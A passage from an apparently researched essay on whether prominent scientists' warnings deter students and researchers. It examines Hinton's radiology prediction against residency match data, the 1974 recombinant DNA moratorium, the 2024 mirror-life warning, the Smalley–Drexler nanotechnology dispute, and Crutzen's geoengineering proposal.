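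By 2026 few students described AI as decisive in their choice of specialty. RT Medical summarises a survey in *Academic Radiology* of 401 Canadian medical students and residents (doctors in specialty training). Only 2.5%, or about ten people, called AI "extremely influential" on their choice, while 57% reported a slight or moderate influence and 35% reported none. Among those interested in radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. The 2.5% is not directly comparable with the earlier one-sixth, because a slight influence can still decide a close choice and an extreme one can be positive. The summary is also inconsistent, since it gives 91% as the share of respondents interested in radiology whom AI had influenced and 33% as the share it had not.

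### Where students got their doubts

These surveys were about AI in general, so none of them isolates the effect of Hinton's remark. Sit and colleagues blame prominent computer scientists and venture capitalists, helped by the popular media, for the belief that radiologists would soon be unnecessary. But this is their opinion, and they did not ask students where they got the idea. In Park's survey, 57% of students said they got their information about AI from online articles, where they could plausibly have read Hinton's remark.

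Doctors also passed these doubts on to students. Reeder and Lee found that students who had heard about AI from radiologists, radiology residents, family or other medical students were more likely to rank radiology lower because of AI. Gong and colleagues found that students interested in radiology valued the opinions of local radiologists. If Hinton's words influenced students' career choices, they may have done so largely through people the students already knew, much as contacts drew researchers into new topics in the study by Venturini and colleagues. The association Reeder and Lee found could also arise because students already worried about AI asked the doctors around them about it.

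Students in the Canadian survey who had significant exposure to radiology were less anxious about AI, but earlier exposure made no such difference in the American survey.

### What applicants did

Most American medical students enter specialty training, or residency, through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants and hospitals rank each other, and a computer matches them each spring. Hinton addressed his advice to the people who run training, but it could also have influenced students. We can use match data to check whether hospitals cut radiology places and whether students stopped applying for them.

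The table gives the results for diagnostic radiology. The figures for places come from NRMP's *Results and Data 2016 Main Residency Match* (2016) and *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026) and, for 2018 to 2025, from *Matching Plan Committee Notification*, a briefing from the association of radiology programme directors (APDR). The share filled in 2015 comes from *A 15-Year Analysis of International Medical Graduates Matching Into Diagnostic Radiology* (2020) and leaves out a few places reserved for doctors with earlier training. The 2017 figure, from AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018), covers only the small group of places that start straight after medical school.

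| Match year | Places offered | Share filled | Places per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,156 | 86.7% | – |
| 2016 | 1,168 | 95.4% | – |
| 2017 | – | 99.2% | – |
| 2018 | 1,099 | 99.1% | 55 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 98.4% | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 96.9% | 64 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 98.5% | 60 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 99.9% | 53 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 100% | 50 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 99.7% | 52 |
| 2025 | 1,230 | 98.4% | 57 |
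| 2026 | 1,268 | 97.6% | about 61 |

Hospitals did not follow the advice. The drop in training places between 2016 and 2018 seems to have occurred because interventional radiology, which uses imaging to guide procedures such as unblocking arteries, became a separate specialty with its own places. Interventional places grew from 15 in 2016 to 245 in 2026. Across both specialties, places rose by 28% over the decade.

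Students did not turn away from radiology either. Most 2017 applicants had applied before Hinton spoke, so the 2018 match was the first in which everyone could have acted on his remark from the start, and 99% of places filled. Replying to Gong and colleagues in *Growing Student Interest in Radiology Amidst AI Fears*, Purohit (2019) pointed out that applications had risen by 39% between the 2015 and 2018 matches. That comparison overstates the growth, because 2015 was an exceptionally bad year for radiology. A fairer starting point is 2016, the last match before the remark. In the main track, which begins in the second year after medical school, applicants rose from 1,360 in 2016 to 1,741 in 2026. The share of final-year students at American MD schools who ranked at least one programme in that track rose from 4.4% to 5.0%, so growth in the number of medical students doesn't account for the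 whole increase.

The share of places filled is a poor measure of deterrence, though, because radiology has more applicants than places, so another applicant usually takes the place of a student who stays away. The number of applicants is a more sensitive measure, and it dipped by about 10% between 2018 and 2020, as implied by the rise in places per 100 applicants from 55 to 64. Most American medical students take four years to graduate, so many of the 2020 applicants had started medical school just before Hinton spoke. Graduates of American MD schools also took a smaller share of the filled places in 2020 (69%) than in 2016 (73%) or 2026 (72%).

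This pattern fits a modest, delayed deterrent effect, but there are other explanations. MD graduates' share of the places had been falling since at least 2006, when it was about 90%. Interventional radiology was also attracting students who might once have chosen diagnostic radiology. Purohit counted 607 applications for 133 interventional places in 2018, and noted a common belief that procedures were safe from AI. Fear of AI may therefore have moved some students from diagnostic to interventional radiology.

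The dip did not last, whatever its cause. In 2023, 2,054 people applied for 1,176 places, and every place filled (Radiology Business, 2023). Applicant numbers then fell by 6.5% in the first year (Radiology Business, 2024), and APDR's preliminary count for 2026 was 15.5% below the 2023 peak. Among students at American MD schools, applicants to radiology fell by 19% from their peak, compared with 10% for all specialties together. The new decline began after chatbots had made AI a daily topic and Hinton had started warning about its dangers to humanity, so renewed worry about AI may be part of the reason. His 2016 remark is hard to blame, because applications had grown for several years before this decline began.

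### Why the surveys and the applications differ

The surveys over-represent people interested in radiology. In Reeder and Lee's sample, 17.7% ranked it first even after taking AI into account. That is several times the national share of MD students who ranked any programme in radiology's main track in 2016 or 2026. People who were considering radiology, or worrying about it, were probably more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Most respondents also had time to change their minds before applying.

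The stated influence could still be real, because applications might have risen even faster without AI. A count of applicants cannot show how many people would have applied if nobody had predicted the end of radiology. If AI deterred one-sixth of potential applicants in 2026, the main track would otherwise have had nearly 2,100 applicants instead of 1,741.

The surveys by Atalay and colleagues make such a large effect harder to believe. In both 2017 and 2021, 23% of students ruled out radiology because of AI. Those in medical school during the first survey applied mainly in the matches from 2018 to 2021, and those in school during the second applied mainly from 2022 to 2025. Yet APDR's ratios imply that radiology had roughly a fifth more applicants nationally in the later period. The surveys covered one institution, which may not be typical, but the share of students who said that AI had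 put them off was evidently a poor guide to how many would apply. Some of these students had probably decided against radiology on other grounds, such as wanting more contact with patients, and AI was a respectable reason to give.

### Did the remark cause the shortage of radiologists?

Gans quotes an essay by Deena Mousa reporting that vacancy rates in American radiology were at record highs in 2025 and that radiologists' average income had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. A popular explanation for the shortage is that students took Hinton's advice.

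This can only be true if training places went unfilled. From 2018 to 2026, hospitals offered 10,516 places in diagnostic radiology, and the match left 135 of them (1.3%) empty. This overstates the loss, because programmes can fill leftover places in a later round. Training also takes at least five years after medical school, so residents who matched in 2022 or later have yet to qualify. The matches from 2018 to 2021 left 80 places empty across the country, and Hinton can't have been responsible for all of them.

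The slump before Hinton spoke was worse. UCLA2014, a member of a student doctors' forum, posted official figures in *New 2014 NRMP Charting Outcomes* (2014) showing that the number of final-year American students matching into diagnostic radiology fell from 883 in 2011 to 768 in 2014. In the 2015 match, a year and a half before Hinton spoke, about 150 places went unfilled, more than in all nine matches from 2018 to 2026 combined. RT Medical dates a dip in applications to just after Watson's debut in late 2015, but the share of places filled rose in both of the next two matches.

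The number of training places is a more likely cause. American hospitals offered 1,176 places in diagnostic radiology in both 2014 and 2023. The specialty could not train many more radiologists, however many students wanted to join it, except in interventional radiology.

Demand for imaging kept growing. In Canada, where Hinton gave the advice, the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Advancing Radiology in 2026* says that provincial investment has not kept pace with demand and that patients are waiting longer than ever for imaging. Sit and colleagues describe an acute shortage in Britain, citing a workforce census for 2018. Hinton's remark in late 2016 could not have reduced the number of qualified British radiologists by 2018, because anyone it put off would still have been years from qualifying. It may have made later British recruitment harder, but the American figures cannot show whether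 it did.

### Radiologists' replies and Hinton's correction

Radiologists have mostly answered Hinton by describing the rest of their job. According to Mousa's essay, interpreting images takes up about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes to supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and deciding which scans a patient needs. The author of a 2026 article published by the American College of Radiology (ACR) accepts that AI will certainly disrupt the specialty but argues that it cannot train residents or replace a colleague whom other doctors can consult. One radiologist in the interview study *Understanding Factors Motivating Trainees to Pursue a Career in Radiology* urged students "not to run away from radiology" and said that radiologists would never become unnecessary. That forecast is at least as confident as Hinton's, and the radiologist who made it has a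 stake in recruitment.

Hinton's outer limit of ten years ran out in autumn 2026, and radiologists are still reading scans, increasingly with AI assistance. RT Medical says that very few hospitals have handed core reading tasks to AI, and that commercial tools mainly support the radiologist's decision. Mousa found in 2025 that most of these tools looked for a single finding in one type of image, so covering even part of a day's work would mean switching between dozens of programs. Better software would not remove every obstacle. American developers who retrain a model need new regulatory approval, and insurers worry that one faulty system could harm many patients at once. Yee (2026), in *Week in Review*, also describes a study in which AI flagged more lung nodules on CT scans but did not make radiologists faster.

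Hinton had begun to moderate his position by 2018, when he published an article that Sit and colleagues cite as a sign that some of those who had predicted the rapid end of radiologists were becoming more cautious. His original remark remained far better known. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports a fuller correction, in which Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and got the timing wrong. He still thought the direction was right, with AI making radiologists more efficient and more accurate.

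Hinton returned to the subject in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He now attributes his mistake partly to not fully understanding what radiologists do and partly to the elasticity of healthcare, meaning that people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper or quicker. If faster reading leads doctors to order more scans, a hospital may need as many radiologists as before, even if the software reads images as well as Hinton expected.

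## Biologists who asked their own field to stop: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Hinton was advising a profession he did not belong to, and it ignored him. Biologists have several times asked their own field to stop certain work, and it mostly did in 1974, over recombinant DNA, and in 2024, over mirror life. Both times they named the experiments they wanted colleagues to avoid. Following such a request requires less of a young researcher than following, for example, Yoshua Bengio's 2026 appeal to leave AI companies, because the biologist can keep the same job and supervisor and work on something else.

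### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points and join pieces from different species. They put this recombinant DNA into bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which copied it. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, and nobody knew what would happen if the new combinations got out of the lab.

In July 1974, eleven American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would have given bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria lacked. The second would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself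 inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments with other animal DNA.

The biologists who called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would hold back worthwhile work. They wanted it to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate methods of containing the molecules. They asked the director of the NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

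Some of the signatories were among the researchers furthest ahead with the technique, and they were holding back their own work as well as asking others to wait. According to the historical article *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg's committee at first had six other members, and Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen also decided to sign. Ronald Davis and David Hogness signed too. All four had done experiments that the letter cited to show what the technique could do.

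Researchers at other laboratories were already requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, and some planned to insert DNA from tumour viruses. Berg had given up an experiment of that type two years earlier, and he told Time, in *DOOMSDAY*, that the requests were a real shock.

*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how two of the letter's signatories told scientific meetings in Belgium and New York about it in May and June, before it appeared. Charles Weissmann and Lennart Philipson, European biologists who hoped to use the technique, heard about it in New York. They and ten others then wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization, asking it to consider the safety problems urgently and to provide special laboratories for risky work. They took the warning seriously, but they intended to keep working on the subject and wanted somewhere safe to do the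 experiments.

### Why laboratories complied

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the moratorium, but all of them observed it. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the radiology case. There had been no accident with recombinant DNA, and no new grants rewarded restraint, so laboratories that were ready to start probably would not have waited if nobody had asked them to.

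But the signatories had institutional standing as well as personal reputations. They wrote as a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and they wanted the NIH, which funded much of American biomedical research, to draw up rules. A laboratory head who went ahead might have expected trouble with the next grant. Biologists also had a shared reason for restraint. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later remark that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

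The full moratorium was also short. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by several lawyers, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment, and that a few experiments should wait for better containment.

Asilomar has become the standard example of scientists regulating themselves, but historians tend to be less admiring. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), Luis Campos of Rice University calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants did not begin to set guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability. In *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, Cobb (2025) notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons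 and could have told the others more about deliberate misuse.

In June 1976 the NIH issued rules for the laboratories it funded. It banned a few experiments and sorted the rest by risk. The riskier ones required special laboratories, weakened bacteria or both.

### What the delay cost young biologists

Without a count of students who changed their plans, the best evidence is individual careers and the growth of the field. The public argument after Asilomar disrupted some young biologists' work more than the moratorium had. Lydia Villa-Komaroff was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work there. She moved to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where her experiments kept failing. The council let the work resume in 1977, and Villa-Komaroff returned, having lost about a year. In 1978 she was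 first author of a paper describing bacteria that made rat proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin. A history of the field would be less likely to include someone whose project never recovered.

Biologists also did the safety research that Berg and colleagues had asked for. Roy Curtiss's laboratory at the University of Alabama developed a strain of *E. coli* too weak to survive long outside the laboratory. At the NIH, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and others put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The mice did not become infected. Critics objected that one virus could not represent all others, but such results helped persuade the NIH to relax its rules at the end of the 1970s and again, much further, in the early 1980s.

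By then the field was growing fast. Boyer had co-founded Genentech, one of the first genetic engineering companies, two months before the NIH issued its rules. In 1978 the company and its collaborators made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it in 1982. The warning can't have kept many researchers out of the field for long, though more might have entered sooner without it.

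The signatories never agreed on whether the pause had been worthwhile. James Watson, the most famous of them, soon called it a mistake that had burdened researchers with pointless rules. Berg kept defending Asilomar, which he believed had won the public's trust. Watson's complaint relies partly on hindsight, because much of the reassuring evidence came from experiments the letter had prompted.

### How a plan to build mirror cells became a warning

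Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror cell would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

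Immune systems and predators recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium that escaped from a laboratory might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little immune resistance, and spread with few predators.

Chemists at Purdue University raised this danger briefly in 1992, after another team reported the first mirror-image protein. Biologists took little notice. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that the argument was almost entirely theoretical at the time. In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to propose bold projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and making mirror bacteria was a leading choice. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was there, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool. Nobody at the meeting specialised in immunology or infectious disease.

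The NSF then gave a group of researchers a grant to design and build mirror cells. Ireland (2026) puts the grant at $4 million in *Danger in the mirror*, while Asimov Press puts it at $3 million in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. One recipient was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. Chinese, German and European funders also supported mirror biology.

Meanwhile the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had started paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biological risks. Esvelt came to suspect that nobody had properly examined the risk from mirror life. Over dinner in February 2022 he explained it to Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, and none could find a flaw. By early 2024 a larger group, including Adamala and the Nobel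 laureate Jack Szostak, was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Relman and an Open Philanthropy staff member then visited Glass, who told Ornes that 20 years of his work "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe".

In December 2024 the group published its warning, *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues), in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The warning has 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. According to Asimov Press, two of the signatories, Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay, had hoped to help create mirror life but changed their minds.

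These researchers wrote the published warning, so it can't have persuaded them. They had changed their minds in private, over months of conversation with colleagues and specialists who could answer each objection. In the study by Venturini and colleagues, repeated contact also drew coauthors into new topics. A student who read about the warning in the news had no comparable experience.

### What the signatories would stop

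Adamala and colleagues recommend a ban on research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and they want funders to say they won't pay for it. They also recommend that no one produce a complete set of mirror genes or proteins for a cell. But they want no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for medicine or research, and they say much of the work on ordinary synthetic cells should continue. The ban would last unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous.

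Researchers gave up far less by heeding this warning than by heeding Berg's. In 1974 several groups were preparing to use the new technique, and a group that waited could see another publish first. Mirror life was probably at least a decade off when Adamala and colleagues wrote, so a doctoral student who accepted their advice gave up a goal they could not have reached in a thesis. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that by July 2026 nobody knew of a research group trying to build a mirror organism. That is weak evidence that the warning worked, since nobody was able to build one anyway. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland describes the earlier projects as "scaled back or abandoned", but does not say how many of them ended because of the warning. The NSF grant dated from 2019 and may simply have ended on schedule.

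### Funders and official reviews

The response from institutions is easier to trace. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, the chair of the Institut Pasteur ethics committee said that scientists should not pursue research to create mirror life. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium as a precaution. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to mirror microbes, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. Britain's main research funder did not go as far. It added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

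By February 2026, no major scientific body had imposed a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed, because a ban limited to work that would lead directly to mirror life seemed uncontroversial to him. In March, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that progress on mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create.

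Some of the signatories helped to found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that was involved in much of this activity and receives money from Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation, among others. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025. Gillum and Daemmrich, who organised another workshop in Washington three days later, note in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* that the fund supported theirs too. It also provides staff for a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. An organisation with staff and money can keep a warning in circulation for years, which may be one reason why the 2024 warning lasted and the one from 1992 did not. Because the fund was involved in much of this activity, the number of meetings doesn't show how many people independently judged the danger to be real.

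Not all the invited experts agreed with the fund. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that some speakers at the September workshop saw great promise and few risks in mirror molecules. Others wanted clear stopping points on the way to mirror cells. One speaker noted that significant evidence needed to judge the threat was missing.

### The dispute over mirror ribosomes

The hardest case is the ribosome, the structure inside a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins for use as drugs. These proteins tend to last longer in the body because natural enzymes struggle to break them down. But making a mirror ribosome would also be a big step towards a mirror cell, and Adamala would draw the line at the ribosome. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016.

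In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) argues against early limits. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a mirror ribosome is still years away. A whole mirror bacterium would require hundreds or thousands of components, correctly folded and assembled, and nobody has yet assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from ready-made biological parts. Zhu proposes using the assembly of an ordinary cell as the checkpoint, because he thinks a mirror version would be so much harder that governments would still have time to act. Meanwhile, dozens of mirror molecules are in development as possible drugs for cancer, infections and other diseases.

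Zhu compares limiting mirror biology to banning gene cloning long before it yielded insulin. The comparison doesn't fit the history very well, because biologists did suspend some gene cloning in 1974 and still produced human insulin in bacteria four years later. But most of that suspension ended within months, whereas a limit on mirror ribosomes could last for decades and might delay drugs for longer.

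Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*). He told Ornes that the threat was about number 382 on his list of dangers to humanity. Yet at the National Academies workshop, Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. One expert whom Cara (2026) interviewed for *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* did not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody had come close to making mirror life.

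It is much less clear whether the warning has already deterred useful work. Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, as saying that "we should not restrict research too early". But neither Zhu nor Ireland gives numbers for cancelled projects, lost grants or students who went elsewhere. Ornes raises the possibility that scientists are censoring themselves. A student might well avoid a laboratory that makes mirror drugs for fear that a hiring committee will confuse them with mirror life, even though Adamala and colleagues explicitly support work on such drugs. Comparing grant applications and student numbers in mirror chemistry before and after December 2024 with those in similar branches of chemistry would show whether this is happening.

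### Safety research after each warning

Both groups of signatories asked for restraint and for research on the danger. Berg's generation could begin that research quickly because they could test the hazard. They could put a virus's genes into a weakened bacterium, give it to mice and see what happened. Reassuring results then removed much of the reason for further tests. The episode produced lasting routines, including containment levels and university committees that review experiments, rather than a large new field for students to join.

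Testing a mirror bacterium directly would mean making one, so researchers have to study its parts or use simulations. Adamala and colleagues suggested studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and how to detect mirror bacteria. Fady's centre has run simulations in which few existing antibiotics looked likely to work against a mirror bacterium. It has also listed further questions and offers grants to people who want to answer them. In November 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that detection might now be possible.

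This body of work is small for a danger that its discoverers consider a threat to most life on Earth, and after two years it is too early to say whether the work will last. Critics point out that glycans, sugars that help immune systems tell their own cells from foreign ones, already occur in nature in both left-handed and right-handed forms, so immune systems may be better prepared for mirror bacteria than the signatories fear. Fady most wants to know whether this is true. The question would suit a doctoral student, and Fady thinks anyone with a laboratory and some funding could check.

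## Two Nobel chemists: Smalley on nanotechnology and Crutzen on climate engineering

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life wanted colleagues to avoid particular experiments, whereas two winners of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry tried to change how scientists regarded a whole subject. Richard Smalley called the molecular machines that Eric Drexler had proposed a fantasy, and they remained a marginal subject in chemistry. Paul Crutzen argued that scientists should stop shunning research on cooling the planet artificially, and hundreds took it up.

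### Drexler's machines

Drexler was a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. The book describes "assemblers", tiny devices that would build things by placing reactive molecules precisely. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, summarises Drexler's hopes for them, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler also warned that self-copying assemblers would threaten life on Earth. He thought their development was inevitable, so he wanted the United States and its allies to study them vigorously and prepare safeguards.

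Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Texas, was one of the people who entered the field because of the book. He read it in 1991 and later called it "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". He wrote this during a quarrel with Drexler, when he had no reason to flatter him.

Smalley shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He became a leading advocate of a national nanoscale research programme and, according to MIT Technology Review, ran a new $33 million centre for nanoscale science at Rice. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published a magazine essay on the dangers of such technologies. Smalley worried that the field would lose its public support because of this sort of speculation. Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* records his response in a government report,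 where he called self-copying nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy". He set out his technical objections in September 2001 in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, which had a subheading giving "never" as the answer to how soon such robots would arrive.

### Could an assembler work?

Smalley first objected that several atoms move at once in a reaction, so a machine would need a separate "finger" to control each one. He thought the fingers, which would also be made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space, and that the atoms they held would stick to them.

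Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it that December with three further letters between the two men. He said that none of his designs had fingers, and that an assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule and press it against the right spot. The atoms inside the molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours without further help. In one of his proposed reactions, a tool pushes a carbon-bearing molecule into a strained bond, twists it 90 degrees to break one link and pulls away to break another, leaving carbon behind. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without gripping single atoms.

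Smalley focused on the enzymes. They work in water, so they cannot make anything unstable in water, and no living thing makes steel or a crystal of silicon. An assembler that relied on enzymes could therefore make only a narrow range of products. One that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that, in Smalley's view, nobody had discovered.

Drexler answered that his model was a factory, with no living cells or swarms of roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, rather than leaving them to drift about in a solvent as they do in a flask. This would prevent most unwanted reactions, because the molecules involved would never meet. He calculated that well-chosen steps could run about a million times a second with very few errors.

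Smalley accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but said it would usually be the wrong reaction, because the atoms have to follow one particular path out of a huge number and an arm can push in only a few directions. Drexler proposed changing the conditions or choosing another product if the reaction gave the wrong one. Smalley expected the combinations that worked reliably to make "a very, very short list".

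Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley was also too quick to assume that precise chemistry requires enzyme-like tools in a liquid. As Drexler noted, chemists already make diamond by depositing it from vapour. But Smalley asked a good question about how many reactions a machine could control by position alone. Drexler could answer it only with theory and computer models, and Smalley offered no calculation showing that the proposed reactions would fail, so they would have learned more from an experiment than from exchanging more letters.

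In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley turned from chemistry to young people. He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston, who had been invited to write essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he had read the best 30. Nearly half of the writers believed self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of these students were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," Smalley wrote, and he asked other chemists to help him reassure the children.

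Thirty prizeworthy essays are a small and unusual sample. They suggest that Drexler's warning, or the films and novels it inspired, had reached teenagers, but they don't show that it put anyone off. The students were keen enough on nanotechnology to write about it, and Smalley himself had entered the field through a book that contained the same warning.

### What became of molecular manufacturing

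By 2003 scientists were using "nanotechnology" for so many kinds of work on small structures that Drexler had started calling his goal "molecular manufacturing". Having separate names made it easier for a funder to support one and ignore the other. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians in Washington thought they were paying for Drexler's vision, while the industry's representatives had much more modest products in mind.

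Drexler wanted an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed two days after the exchange appeared, instead provided for a National Research Council study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules fall into place by themselves. Chemists were already doing this. The council did consider Drexler's ideas in its 2006 review, and found that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems would work. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. This verdict was much milder than Smalley's, but it offered little to researchers whose work was purely theoretical.

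Drexler complained that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American progress. He may have been right, but neither he nor Smalley had any figures on students or grants. In *The Evolution of Nanomachinery*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, csy (2001) pointed readers to an article by another eminent sceptic, the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. Whitesides also doubted mechanical assemblers and thought biology and chemistry were better guides.

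The lack of workable experiments probably did more than Smalley's ridicule to keep young chemists away. Drexler had published the basic idea in 1981 and a detailed technical book in 1992, so chemists had had years to take it up before Smalley attacked it. A doctoral student also needs a project that one person can finish. Drexler himself said that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" would never achieve molecular manufacturing, which needed a large engineering programme with a common design. Students could work on some of the early steps he listed, such as protein engineering or moving atoms with a scanning probe, but they didn't need to mention assemblers and had good reason not to.

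Smalley's ridicule could still have discouraged the experiments that might have made the subject workable. He also had influence over funding, having helped to bring about the national programme that many young researchers hoped would support their work. A student who avoided assemblers after 2001 might have found his chemical arguments convincing, feared looking childish, or guessed where the grants would go.

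### Crutzen's proposal

Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer. He had already started public debates on nuclear winter and on the Anthropocene, his name for an era in which humans dominate the planet. In August 2006 the journal *Climatic Change* published his essay on solar geoengineering, or cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space.

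*Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) starts from a dilemma about air pollution. Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that cool it. The particles also contribute to more than 500,000 early deaths a year, so governments have to clean up the sulphur, but doing so would remove some of the cooling. Crutzen suggested putting a much smaller amount of sulphur into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the weather. Less would be needed there because particles last one to two years, compared with about a week near the ground.

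He worked out the quantities from the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991. Six months afterwards about 6 million tonnes of its sulphur remained in the stratosphere, and the estimated cooling effect was 4.5 watts per square metre:

4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75 watts per square metre for each million tonnes

Removing the polluting particles would add about 1.4 watts per square metre of warming. Each million tonnes in the layer would offset 0.75 watts per square metre, so offsetting that warming would take about 1.9 million tonnes. Offsetting a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 4 watts per square metre, would take about 5.3 million tonnes. Crutzen estimated that maintaining the layer would cost $25–50 billion a year for the smaller amount.

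Crutzen said repeatedly that cutting emissions would be far better, and that nobody should use his idea to excuse weak climate policy. He warned of damage to the ozone layer and of unforeseen effects. But he called the political response to climate change "grossly disappointing" and said that research on climate engineering "should not be tabooed". Only one group, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, had modelled the scheme, and only crudely, by dimming the sun by 1.8% in a climate model. He suggested that other researchers repeat the exercise with realistic particles, study the effects on living things and, if the results were encouraging, move on to small tests in the atmosphere.

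### The taboo and the fight over publication

The idea was decades old. In 1965, advisers to the American president had suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans, as Ina Möller, a political scientist at Wageningen University, points out in SRM360's *Different Takes*, a 2026 collection of reflections on the essay. In 1992, the US National Academy of Sciences had discussed putting particles in the stratosphere.

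Most climate scientists nevertheless avoided climate engineering. Their main reason was what *Attempts at Geoengineering* (Morton, 2009) calls moral hazard, the possibility that people may do less to prevent global warming if they believe technology can deal with it. *The Laureate as Public Intellectual* (Fahy, 2023) lists other objections: research could divert money from cutting emissions, make a dangerous technology look legitimate, and raise the question of who would control it. According to Scientific American's *Geoengineering*, scientists and environmentalists commonly saw such schemes as "silly and even immoral".

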